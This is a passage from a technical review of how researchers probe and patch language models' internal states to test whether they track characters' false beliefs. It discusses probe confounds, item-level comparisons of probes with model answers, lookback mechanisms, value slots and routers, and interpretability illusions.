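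Averaging over splits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. All 100 splits reshuffle the same stories, and Zhu and colleagues report the ten heads with the highest averages. The confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2% for the best head therefore reflects variation between splits, not how well the head would do on new stories. Choosing the heads on one set of stories and reporting their accuracy on another would fix this, provided all texts from the same story are kept in the same set.

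The words "does not see" can't predict the protagonist label by themselves. But a head could get every pair of Noor stories right by following a surface rule that picks the old contents if those words appear and the new contents otherwise. A probe on this head would be perfect on such stories even though the head doesn't track belief.

Zhu and colleagues found that the joint-label directions depended on words from several phrases, including those describing the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. But the rule about old and new contents would also need several of these words.

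A better control tests the trained probe on stories where the rule gives the wrong answer. BigToM has such stories, including the one with the musician, and Bortoletto and colleagues used them to check their steering method. Researchers could also use the design in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, where Carol sees one person paint a cup but not the other. Every story then mentions both seeing and not seeing, and the order of events varies independently of what Carol saw. That paper used these stories for interventions, but they would suit probes equally well.

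The oracle label is easier to predict from surface cues. In the BigToM stories that Zhu and colleagues reproduce, healthy coral becomes damaged, fresh flowers wilt and a working projector turns off. The event always happens, so the statement describing the changed situation is always true, and it is often the more negative of the two statements. A probe could learn to label the more negative statement true without using the story. This could help explain how a model with 70 million parameters reached 95%.

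Testing a probe on the statements without their stories, or adding stories in which the event never happens, would expose this shortcut. Until someone rules it out, high oracle accuracy is weak evidence that a model represents the facts of the story. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly warns that truth probes in general may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

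**Learning the task inside the probe.** A flexible probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. Zhu and colleagues also tried a small neural network with 256 hidden units as a probe, and accuracy rose, which they take as a sign of more complex structure in the activations. But such a network can combine "matches the real contents" with "Noor saw the swap" by itself, so its success doesn't show that the language model has combined them.

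Keeping the probe linear limits this problem, but linear probes can have many parameters too, up to 16,385 in the study by Bortoletto and colleagues. As a control, they shuffled the labels at random, and accuracy fell to chance. In a second control, they reduced the activations to their 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most. A fairly small number of components generally preserved most of the accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on thousands of adjustable weights.

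They conclude from these controls that the representations are structured and not by-products of spurious correlations. The first control is too weak to support this conclusion, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, so a probe that relied on a surface cue would also fall to chance. And no probe, however flexible, can predict independently shuffled labels on new texts. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced control tasks for probes in 2019, gave each word a fixed random label, so a probe that could memorise the labels would succeed on new sentences. Their control therefore does test the probe's flexibility.

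A probe that detects only the facts of a story, and not what the character believes, scores 50% on a balanced set but 80% on a set where 80% of the stories involve true beliefs. Reporting accuracy separately for true-belief and false-belief stories, as Zhu and colleagues do, exposes this problem. Their best protagonist head reached 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories, so true-belief stories alone don't account for its success.

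Even so, the head may not succeed on both versions of the same story. With these two accuracies, it could get both versions right in anywhere from 57% to 76% of matched pairs. A both-correct score for the probe would give the actual share and make the probe easier to compare with the model's answers.

**Tracking something more general than belief.** In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. That representation can be a belief, but it can also be an outdated photograph, which the researchers also tested. Photographs have no beliefs, but one of Noor's pitcher taken before the swap would still show oat milk.

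A belief probe might therefore pick up a general signal of mismatch. To check this, a researcher could train the probe on stories about beliefs and test it on matched stories about photographs. If it worked equally well on both, the information it used would not be specific to belief. The model could still have belief-specific processing elsewhere, a possibility Sahin and colleagues leave open.

### When to probe

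Zhu et al. and Bortoletto et al. recorded activations at the end of a belief statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." By then the model may have begun comparing the statement with the story. A researcher could instead record activations at the end of the story, at the end of a question about Noor's belief, or after the model has reasoned in writing.

Where to probe matters if models work out a belief only when the text calls for it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that models re-read the relevant value from the context when a question asks for it, instead of keeping it in a dedicated store. A probe at the end of the story could then miss a belief that becomes available a few tokens later. To compare tracking with the stated answer, it makes most sense to record activations at the last token before the answer, in the same run that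 produces it.

Written reasoning makes the timing harder to choose. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained one set of probes on the last three tokens of the prompt and another on the last three tokens of the reasoning. Then they tested both on states of the grid that were missing from the training data:

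| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent holds the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| The agent's location to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

These results concern the state of the environment, not a character's belief. The prompt states whether the agent holds the key, so the probe may need to do little more than recover a recent sentence to score perfectly before reasoning. Still, the study shows that the same method can give quite different results for the same decisions at two points in a run.

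The drop may occur because the final tokens of the reasoning carry more information about the chosen action and less about the situation that led to it. Okcu and colleagues report that the model's actions became more consistent with the decoded state over the same interval. The drop doesn't mean that the model lost the information about the key, because the prompt stays in the context and attention heads can still read from it.

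Probes can also miss information that a model can report. The researchers asked the model whether the cell to the agent's left was a wall in 15 states of the grid. The model answered correctly every time, while the probes were right only 73.3% of the time, both before and after reasoning. The model answered in a separate run, so it may have worked out the answer only when asked. Even so, a researcher relying on the probes alone would have underestimated what the model could work out.

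With stories about belief, a probe can also overstate how well the model tracks beliefs internally. Once the model has written "Noor still thinks it's oat milk", a probe at the end of the reasoning may only be picking up that sentence. Recording activations both before and after the reasoning helps to detect this, as does training a second classifier on the text of the reasoning alone to see whether the activations add any information.

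### Probes on newer models

Mistral-7B, Llama-2 and Pythia all date from 2023. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a probe on a text model released in 2025 or 2026 to predict what a character in a written story believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answer questions about nested beliefs, but it used interventions instead of probes.

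The closest results come from models that process images or video as well as text. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied protagonist and oracle probes to such models, including LLaVA-Next-Video. Many attention heads encoded the protagonist's perspective, whereas only a small group did in Mistral-7B.

*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) tested a small version of Gemma 4, released in 2026, and three older models on scenes in which two agents open gates for a third. In the true-belief version, the protagonist is close enough to see a key event, such as the third agent crossing. In the false-belief version, the event happens outside the protagonist's view. The probes classified statements such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing".

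Probe accuracy was 94.5% for Gemma 4 and between 78.1% and 93.3% for the other models, where chance is 50%. The researchers included scenes in which the event never happens, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting the event alone. They trained the probes and ranked the heads on half of the 444 scenes, and kept the other half for the experiments that used those heads.

These probes detect whether a character saw something, not what the character believes as a result. In Noor's case, they would detect that she missed the swap, but not that she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. The Gemma 4 result is good evidence that a recent model tracks what another agent can see, but this method has not been used to test whether recent models also track what the agent believes.

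## Comparing probe and answer item by item

Mistral-7B answers 33% of false-belief items correctly, while the best protagonist probe that Zhu and colleagues trained on it is right 76% of the time. These averages limit how many items can be mismatches, where the probe is right about the protagonist's belief and the model's answer is wrong, but they don't give the exact number. Counting the mismatches requires comparing the probe with the answer on each item.

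### What two averages establish

Let $t$ be the share of items on which the probe is right and $a$ the share on which the answer is right. Let $m_1$ be the share with right tracking and a wrong answer, and $m_2$ the share with a right answer and wrong or missing tracking. Items on which both are right add equally to $t$ and $a$, so

$$t - a = m_1 - m_2$$

Since $m_2$ can't be negative, $m_1$ is at least $t - a$. Equal averages show very little about how often the probe and answer disagree. If each is right on half the items, they could disagree on none or all of them.

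The averages being compared must also cover the same kind of item. Mistral's answers are right on 95% of true-belief items and 33% of false-belief items. Suppose we knew only that the probe is about 80% accurate over equal numbers of both kinds. It can score at most 100% on true-belief items, so it must score at least 60% on false-belief items. The probe would then be right and the answer wrong on at least 60 − 33 = 27% of false-belief items. Subtracting 33% from 80% would wrongly give a minimum of 47%, because the 80% also covers true-belief items.

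With the probe's actual score on false-belief items, 76.2%, the minimum rises to 43%. The true share could be much higher, depending on whether probe and answer go wrong on the same items:

| False-belief items | Fewest mismatches | Unrelated errors | Most mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33% | 25% | 9% |
| Right tracking, wrong answer | 43% | 51% | 67% |
| Right answer, missing tracking | 0% | 8% | 24% |
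| Both wrong | 24% | 16% | 0% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because Zhu and colleagues measured the probe and the model's answers on different items and prompts. They kept the benchmark's test stories out of the probe data. The probe classified single statements, while the model answered a question with two listed options.

The 33% answer score may also be too low. Zhu and colleagues print 33 of the 100 false-belief items, all of which Mistral got wrong at first and right after steering. In 13 of them, Mistral's original reply gave the wrong letter but named the right belief. In one, a fisherman named Kofi has not noticed an approaching storm. Mistral chose option b, the storm, but wrote next to it that Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing "(but he is wrong)". Counting these 13 replies as correct would raise the answer score to 46% and lower the minimum mismatch from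 43% to 30%.

### Filling in the table

To replace these limits with a count, a researcher needs both measurements on every item:

1. Train the probe to predict which of the two listed options the character believes. Vary the order of the options, so that neither their position nor the words "does not see" give the label away.
2. Choose the layer or head using the training stories alone.
3. Run the model once on each new item. Record its answer and the activations at the last token before the answer.
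4. Put each item in one of the four cells, with false-belief and true-belief items in separate tables.
5. Among stories with a wrong false-belief answer, count those where the probe is right on both versions.

The last step guards against a probe that always favours the original milk. Such a probe would make every wrong answer to a false-belief question look like a belief the model tracked but failed to report.

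*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses a table of this kind to compare models' understanding of a situation with their decisions, across 19,663 situations. It measures understanding with questions, so both sides of the table are outputs, but two of its rules also apply to activations. The first is to read a rate such as "decision right, given that all the questions were right" alongside the full table, because different models get the questions right in different situations. The second is to include in the total any questions that a model couldn't answer because of an input limit, and to report their number separately.

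### Mismatches that come from probe errors

If a model tracks every character's belief and always answers correctly, a probe that is 80% accurate will still be wrong on a fifth of the items. Those items will all go into the cell for right answers with missing tracking, so the probe's errors will look like performance without competence in the model.

Noise also adds items to the other mismatch cell, where the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. A probe that guesses between two options is right half the time, so for a model that gets 67% of false-belief items wrong, guessing alone would put about a third of all false-belief items in this cell.

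**Estimating the noise.** Researchers can estimate how many false mismatches to expect by testing the probe on stories where tracking is hardly in doubt, such as ones that state the character's belief just before the question. If the probe is wrong on 20% of these stories and the model answers 90 of 100 ordinary items correctly, noise alone should produce about 18 apparent cases of missing tracking, give or take 4. Finding 40 would therefore be evidence that tracking is missing, but 20 is within the range expected from noise. The estimate may be too low, because a stated belief is probably easier to decode than one the model has to work out.

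Retraining the probe on different splits of the data helps to identify which of its results are noisy. If the probe is right about a story in only half the splits, it can't show whether the model tracks the belief in that story. If it is wrong in every split, either the model isn't tracking the belief or the probe has a systematic fault, and a different kind of probe may help to tell which. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used three methods to decode the first token of the correct answer to factual questions, because reasonable methods disagree about which facts a model has available. They separately counted the cases in which all three succeeded.

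**Comparing with chance.** If the probe's errors are independent of the model's, the share of items where the probe is right and the answer is wrong should be $t(1-a)$, as in the middle column of the Mistral table. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, where seven models counted the items in 520 short lists. OLMo 2 32B gave the right number 30% of the time, while a probe recovered it 96% of the time. The probe was right and the model wrong on 66.5% of lists, and the formula predicts 67%. The two figures were within two percentage points of each other for every model.

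The number of mismatches therefore gave almost no information beyond the two averages. Ait Hou and colleagues rely instead on the probe's accuracy when the model was wrong. That accuracy was 85% to 96%, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On the same activations, a probe trained to predict the number the model gave was right only 40% to 76% of the time.

The same check would work for belief, although guessing between two kinds of milk would be right 50% of the time. It would also rule out the possibility that the probe merely anticipates the model's answer. When the model answers wrongly, its answer is the opposite of the character's belief, so such a probe would score 0% on those items.

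Agreement between probe and answer needs a similar correction. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from unrelated errors. Its value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For Mistral's false-belief items, $p_e$ is 41%. Even in the column with the fewest mismatches, where probe and answer agree on 57% of items, kappa is only 0.27.

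Mistral's 33% comes from 100 items, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 25% to 43%. This uncertainty alone would put the minimum mismatch anywhere from about 34% to 52%. Models also tend to get items built from the same story right or wrong together, so researchers should resample whole stories when they calculate intervals.

Errors can also be too rare to study. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists that paired eight names with eight tasks, followed by random tokens and a question about one name. They reported probe accuracy on wrong answers only for models expected to make at least 30 errors in the test set. That excluded Qwen2.5-14B, which made about 4 errors in 200 trials. Unless researchers wrote harder stories, the same rule would exclude many current models from studies using the classic belief stories, because they make so few mistakes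 on them.

In the 14 remaining models, the probe recovered the right task in about 32% of the wrong answers, on average, compared with 12.5% for picking a listed task at random. Ravulapalli and colleagues caution that this average doesn't show on which trials the model held the right information. A study of belief could likewise estimate how common mismatches are without showing whether one occurred in Noor's story.

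### Unsure probes and unsure answers

Scoring the probe and the model's answer only as right or wrong can turn near-ties into mismatches. If oat milk is correct, and the probe gives it a probability of 52% while the model gives almond milk 51%, the item counts as a correct probe reading with a wrong answer, even though both probabilities are close to 50%.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted disagreements by confidence to explain why probes often beat a model's own answers on factual questions. Some researchers had described the difference as lying: the model has the truth inside and outputs something else. Liu and colleagues tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. They divided the probability of being correct into thirds, for the probe and for the answer, which gives these kinds of disagreement:

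| Probe | Model's answer | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | Confidently wrong | "Deception" |
| Unsure | Confidently wrong | Model confabulation |
| Confidently right | Unsure | Heterogeneity |
| Unsure | Confidently right | Heterogeneity |
| Confidently wrong | Unsure | Probe confabulation |
| Confidently wrong | Confidently right | Probe error |

The word "deception" follows the usage of earlier papers and isn't meant to claim that the models intended anything. Cases with this label were rare on two of the three question sets but not on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where probe errors were also common. On the other two sets, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

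The probe did better on some questions and the model's answer on others, so combining them could help. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the two probabilities, using 500 separate examples to choose the weight. This improved on the probe alone in four of six tests. The largest gain was on science questions with GPT-J, where the model's answers scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. These gains suggest that the answers contained some information the probe had missed.

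Much of the probes' advantage came from *calibration*. When a calibrated probe gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. GPT-J's own probabilities were poorly calibrated on two of the three question sets. With a calibrated probe, researchers could set aside belief items for which no answer gets a high probability, instead of classifying every item.

The probes also had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two question sets and 1.7 points lower on the third. Mistral's probes had the same training advantage over its answers.

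### Later work on factual and logical questions

Later studies found larger gaps. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. The probe helped most when the model showed no preference for the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison more even by scoring probes and output probabilities on the same measure, the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. Probes scored higher in all three models tested, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

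The probe's advantage may still come mostly from how researchers read the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The "yes" score was always higher, but the gap tended to be smaller when the conclusion was invalid. Counting an answer as "yes" only when the gap exceeded a cut-off, fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the output scores did.

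Mistral's 95% and 33% could reflect a similar bias, here towards reality. Researchers could check this by comparing log-odds on matched items, as Trott and colleagues did, before concluding that a probe has found information the output lacks.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives another reason to make this check. On Pythia-1.4B's errors at the end of training, a decoder using the model's final internal state had no detectable advantage over one using only its output scores for the candidate answers. This result comes from one model and one test template.

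Calibration doesn't explain every gap, however. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks only at the half of the questions on which each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong, and probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' own confidence did. Models also differ in whether the probe or the answer is right more often. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) made models answer partway through their reasoning and compared these answers with a probe's. When the two disagreed on one set of general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's early answers were right more often than the probe's, while for GPT-OSS the probe was right more often.

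### Item-level comparisons for belief

As of December 2026, no published study of belief stories appears to tabulate probe verdicts against the model's answers item by item. The closest comparisons use two sets of outputs. *EgoToM* (2025), a benchmark of questions about first-person videos, measures whether a model gets the same clips right when asked about the camera wearer's beliefs and about their actions. Agreement was higher for this pair than for other pairs of question types, partly because the benchmark's designers wrote the belief and action options together.

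*OmniToM* (2026) compares models' answers to belief questions with the models' own lists of the characters' beliefs. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but made errors elsewhere in their list. The paper warns against treating the list as hidden reasoning or as the cause of an answer, because the models produced lists and answers separately.

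## Finding which internal states the answer depends on

Even a complete comparison of a probe's outputs with the model's answers would not show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Researchers can test this by changing the model's activations during a run and checking whether the answer changes.

### What patching can show

Patching is the most common way to find which internal states an answer depends on. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of saving the activations of one component, such as an attention head, while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and pasting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The model may then output "Paris" or "Rome".

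If the model outputs "Paris", the answer depends on something in the copied activations. An output of "Rome" is harder to interpret. The model may not use that component to recall locations, it may have the same information elsewhere, or other components may compensate for the change.

A probe can't show which internal states an answer depends on, because it can also decode information that the model doesn't use. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) cite a pretrained model in which a probe can decode how a text frames a moral issue, although this information has no measurable effect on the model's moral verdicts.

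Patching can also succeed without showing how the model reached its answer. After the last layer, the residual stream at the last token contains everything that determines the next word, so copying all of it always transfers the other run's answer. In the Noor story, this would change "oat milk" to "almond milk". A more informative experiment pairs two stories so that the patched model gives one answer if the copied state contains the answer word and a different one if it contains information from an earlier stage of the computation. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

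### How Llama-3-70B looks up a belief

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about its contents. Some versions state whether Bob and Carla can observe each other's actions.

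These stories are simpler than Noor's because nobody changes a container's contents after someone else has filled it. A character who missed an event should therefore have no belief about it, rather than a false belief like Noor's.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first labels each character, object and drink with its order of appearance in its category. Bob, the bottle and beer are each labeled as first, and Carla, the cup and coffee as second. These labels, called *ordering IDs*, record an item's position, not the word.

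The model then uses the labels to look things up. It places one copy of a label at an earlier token, next to information it may need later, and another copy at a later token. The earlier copy works as an address and the later one as a pointer. When an attention head at the later token finds the address that matches its pointer, it brings over the information next to that address. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback* and describe three of them:

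- **Binding lookback.** The token "beer" holds copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle. If the question is about Bob and the bottle, the last token receives the same two labels. Matching them retrieves the label of the right drink, "first drink".
- **Answer lookback.** The last token uses "first drink" as a pointer and retrieves the word "beer".
- **Visibility lookback.** If the story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model gives this sentence a label of its own. Later tokens use it to retrieve information about Carla, which lets the model answer questions about what Bob learned by watching her.

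The evidence for the answer lookback is especially clear. The original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so that the right answer, tea, is mentioned first. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the model's run on the second story into its run on the original, one layer at a time. The model should output "tea" if the copied state contains the answer itself, but "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if the state contains only the label "first drink".

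Patching between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", while patching from about layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to select the drink's position first and retrieve its name a few layers later. A probe that predicts whether the character believes in the first or the second drink might succeed at both layer 40 and layer 60, but this wouldn't show that the answer depends on different information at each layer.

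Prakash and colleagues located the other steps in the same way:

| What they located | Tokens they patched | Layers with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility label | The sentences about who can observe whom | 10–23 |
| Labels of characters and objects | The character and object words | 20–34 |
| Copies of those labels, next to the drink's own label | The drink words | 33–38 |
| Result of the visibility lookback | Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
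| Label of the right drink | Last token | 34–52 |
| Name of the right drink | Last token | From 56 |

Two results make the account more convincing. Swapping the labels of the characters and objects reliably changed the answer only when the researchers held the activations at the drink words fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer both changed, so they still matched and led to the original drink. Between layers 24 and 31, patching the visibility sentences or the question alone had no effect, but patching both did, as expected if the model matches an address in one with a pointer in the other.

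It is less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves. Blocking attention between sentences suggests that it retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, but Prakash and colleagues present this as speculation because stories with only two characters can't settle the question.

#### Only right answers

Each of the main experiments uses 80 samples that the model answers correctly. These experiments show how the model reaches a right answer, but they can't show which step fails when it gives a wrong one. Llama-3-70B makes few errors on these stories, scoring 95% without information about who can observe whom and 92% with it. Smaller models make many more errors (Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35% and 9%), but Prakash and colleagues ran their interventions only on models that scored above 80% in both conditions.

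They also tried stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. The three models they chose could answer questions about these stories without the visibility sentences, but none could do so consistently when those sentences were included. They again intervened only on the version the models could solve, so the harder version remains an obvious place to look for where the models fail.

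Their experiments on BigToM, the source of the Noor story, are closer to a false-belief test. In one example, the options were oat milk and then almond milk, and almond milk was correct. The researchers patched in the last token's state from an unrelated story whose answer was its first option, and the model answered "oat milk". The patch had this effect between layers 33 and 51, almost the same range as in the restaurant stories. Patching the states at the visibility sentence between true-belief and false-belief stories also changed the answer, up to layer 17.

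Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment on those stories. They also found that the model encodes the labels in different subspaces in the two sets of stories. So a researcher can't assume that a subspace found with Bob and Carla will control the answer about Noor.

### A value slot and a router

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* tests models on stories in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Base models needed a few worked examples in the prompt to complete these reliably.

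Most of the paper's interventions copy only part of the model's state. A method called *distributed alignment search* learns which part, by training a small set of directions so that copying the state along them changes the answer as intended. The model's own weights stay fixed. If $h$ is the state in the original run, $h'$ is the state in the other run and the columns of $P$ are the learned directions, the patched state is

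$$h + PP^{\top}(h' - h)$$

The first set of directions acts at the word that names the colour. The researchers trained these directions on questions about Anna's belief, so that copying the model's internal state along them from a story with another colour changed the answer to that colour. The same directions worked almost as well on questions about the real colour, and directions trained on reality questions also worked on belief questions. Across the three model families, this *cross-frame transfer* was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the full effect on the questions used in training.

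The paper calls this subspace a *value slot*. It holds the colour that a sentence attributes to the cup, but doesn't indicate whether that is the cup's real colour or the colour Anna believes it to be.

The slot also works for beliefs that the story never states. In other items, Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, so the model has to derive Carol's belief from what she saw. Changing whom Carol saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When a story stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. Yet directions trained on stated beliefs largely controlled the answers about derived beliefs, and vice versa, which suggests that both kinds of belief occupy much the same subspace.

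If the slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality, another part of the model's internal state must. The paper locates this *router* at the last token of the question. To test this, the researchers took a second text about a different object and colour, such as one in which someone believes a bowl is green, and copied the learned directions from it into the unfinished sentence "The cup is". Models usually complete this sentence with the real colour, red. The answer should become "green" if the directions carried a colour, or "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if they carried the instruction to report a belief.

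The answer became the believed colour in every case and never the colour from the second text. A separate reality router turned answers about Anna's belief into the real colour just as reliably. Using the wrong router had little or no effect:

| Result | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value slot: cross-frame transfer | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Right router: answers that change to the story's other colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
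| Wrong router: largest effect, as a share of the right router's | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The researchers also removed each router from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0%, as the answers shifted towards the real colour. Removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions, or the router for the other kind of question, changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Accuracy also collapsed in Qwen2.5-7B, although it was only 60% on belief questions to begin with.

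The router may not be specific to belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that directions trained on one kind of non-actual context, such as a hypothetical or a memory, largely controlled the others, including beliefs. Consistent with this, Sahin and colleagues found heads that respond to outdated photographs as well as to false beliefs.

### Perfect probe accuracy at the value slot

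Probing and patching seem to give opposite results at the word naming the colour. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe distinguished whether the word came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer from 1 to 28. But the directions at that word that control the answer affect belief and reality questions almost equally.

The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the same state. The value slot is a small subspace, and the residual stream has thousands of other dimensions that can encode where the word came from. The probe's task is also easy, because "Anna believes the cup is" comes just before "blue", and attention heads can carry this wording to the colour word from the first layers on. The paper's control with shuffled labels put the probe near chance, but this doesn't rule out that the probe only detects the wording.

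*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* also intervenes at the question, where the choice between belief and reality does affect the answer. This avoids two mistakes a researcher might make: concluding from the probe alone that the model separates Anna's belief from reality at this word and uses that separation to answer, or from patching the value slot alone that the model doesn't separate them at all.

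However, the model may use the information that the probe finds. When asked about Anna's belief, it has to pick out the colour from the right sentence, and it could do this using whatever marks "blue" as part of the belief sentence. The paper suggests that its router may be close to the pointer in Prakash and colleagues' account, but notes that confirming this would require intervening on how attention heads match the two. Another useful test would be to remove the information at the colour word and check whether belief answers fail.

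When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may still not have tracked the belief correctly. Suppose a model wrongly answers "red" about Anna, while a probe at the word "blue" correctly identifies it as part of her belief. The probe may have detected only that "blue" follows "Anna believes", which it would do equally well if the model never used this fact to answer any question.

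### Could the trained subspace be an artefact?

Distributed alignment search trains directions until copying activations along them changes the answer, so it may find directions that the model never uses to produce answers without this intervention.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a toy network with three internal numbers. Given an input $x$, it computes $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

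Suppose the network receives the input 1, so its state is $(1, 0, 1)$. A researcher patches in the state for the input 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the intended answer, but the patch produces it by changing the second number, which is 0 in every ordinary run. The third number, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed.

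Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the proposed test for illusions would also flag the third number, which everyone agrees is the right one. They consider a pathway that patching can activate to be a real part of the network, even if it is usually inactive.

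An inactive pathway shows something about what the network could do, but it can't explain why a model answered "almond milk" on a particular run. That explanation has to involve something that was active during the run.

The risk also depends on how flexible the method is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently flexible mappings can match any neural network to any algorithm. With such mappings, they got perfect scores on a name-completion task even from untrained, randomly initialised language models. Both belief studies avoid this extreme by using only linear subspaces.

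Linear subspaces can still exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with copying the whole state at the same place, which needs no training. Their tests covered grammar, names, sentiment and facts about cities, but not beliefs. In six small models, the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. To a first approximation, part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer the other way. At 4,300 places, the trained direction had a significant, though usually small, effect towards the intended answer, while copying the whole state had none that was significant.

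This objection mostly doesn't apply to the main results of Prakash and colleagues. They copied the entire residual stream at the chosen tokens, so the change from "coffee" to "beer" doesn't depend on a trained subspace. They also trained subspaces and found similar effects.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* depends more heavily on training. As controls, the researchers tested the directions on stories they hadn't used for training, compared them with random directions, and looked for effects that the training didn't aim for, such as transfer from belief questions to reality questions. The comparison with random directions is important because these can also change many answers. In the companion study by Steele and colleagues, copying a single random direction changed 58% of answers in Qwen2.5-3B, as did copying a direction built by hand from average activations.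 Copying a trained direction changed 88%.

The removal experiment is the best evidence that the model uses the router in ordinary runs. It isn't a perfect test, however.

In the toy network, removing the misleading direction from an ordinary run changes the state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$. The output drops from 1 to 0, although the network never relied on that direction. A large drop in accuracy therefore can't by itself rule out an artefact. Copying the whole state at the same token and layer, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, would be a better check.

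One of the paper's controls also failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief router into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers. The paper attributes this to second texts that put the model in a slightly unusual state. The same control was uninformative on Mistral-7B.

Makelov and colleagues argue that subspaces of the residual stream, which both belief studies used, are less prone to such artefacts than subspaces inside MLPs. The evidence is good that, at the end of the question, the model selects which value to report, since Prakash and colleagues found a similar selection step without training a subspace. The evidence is weaker that the trained directions are exactly the ones the model uses.

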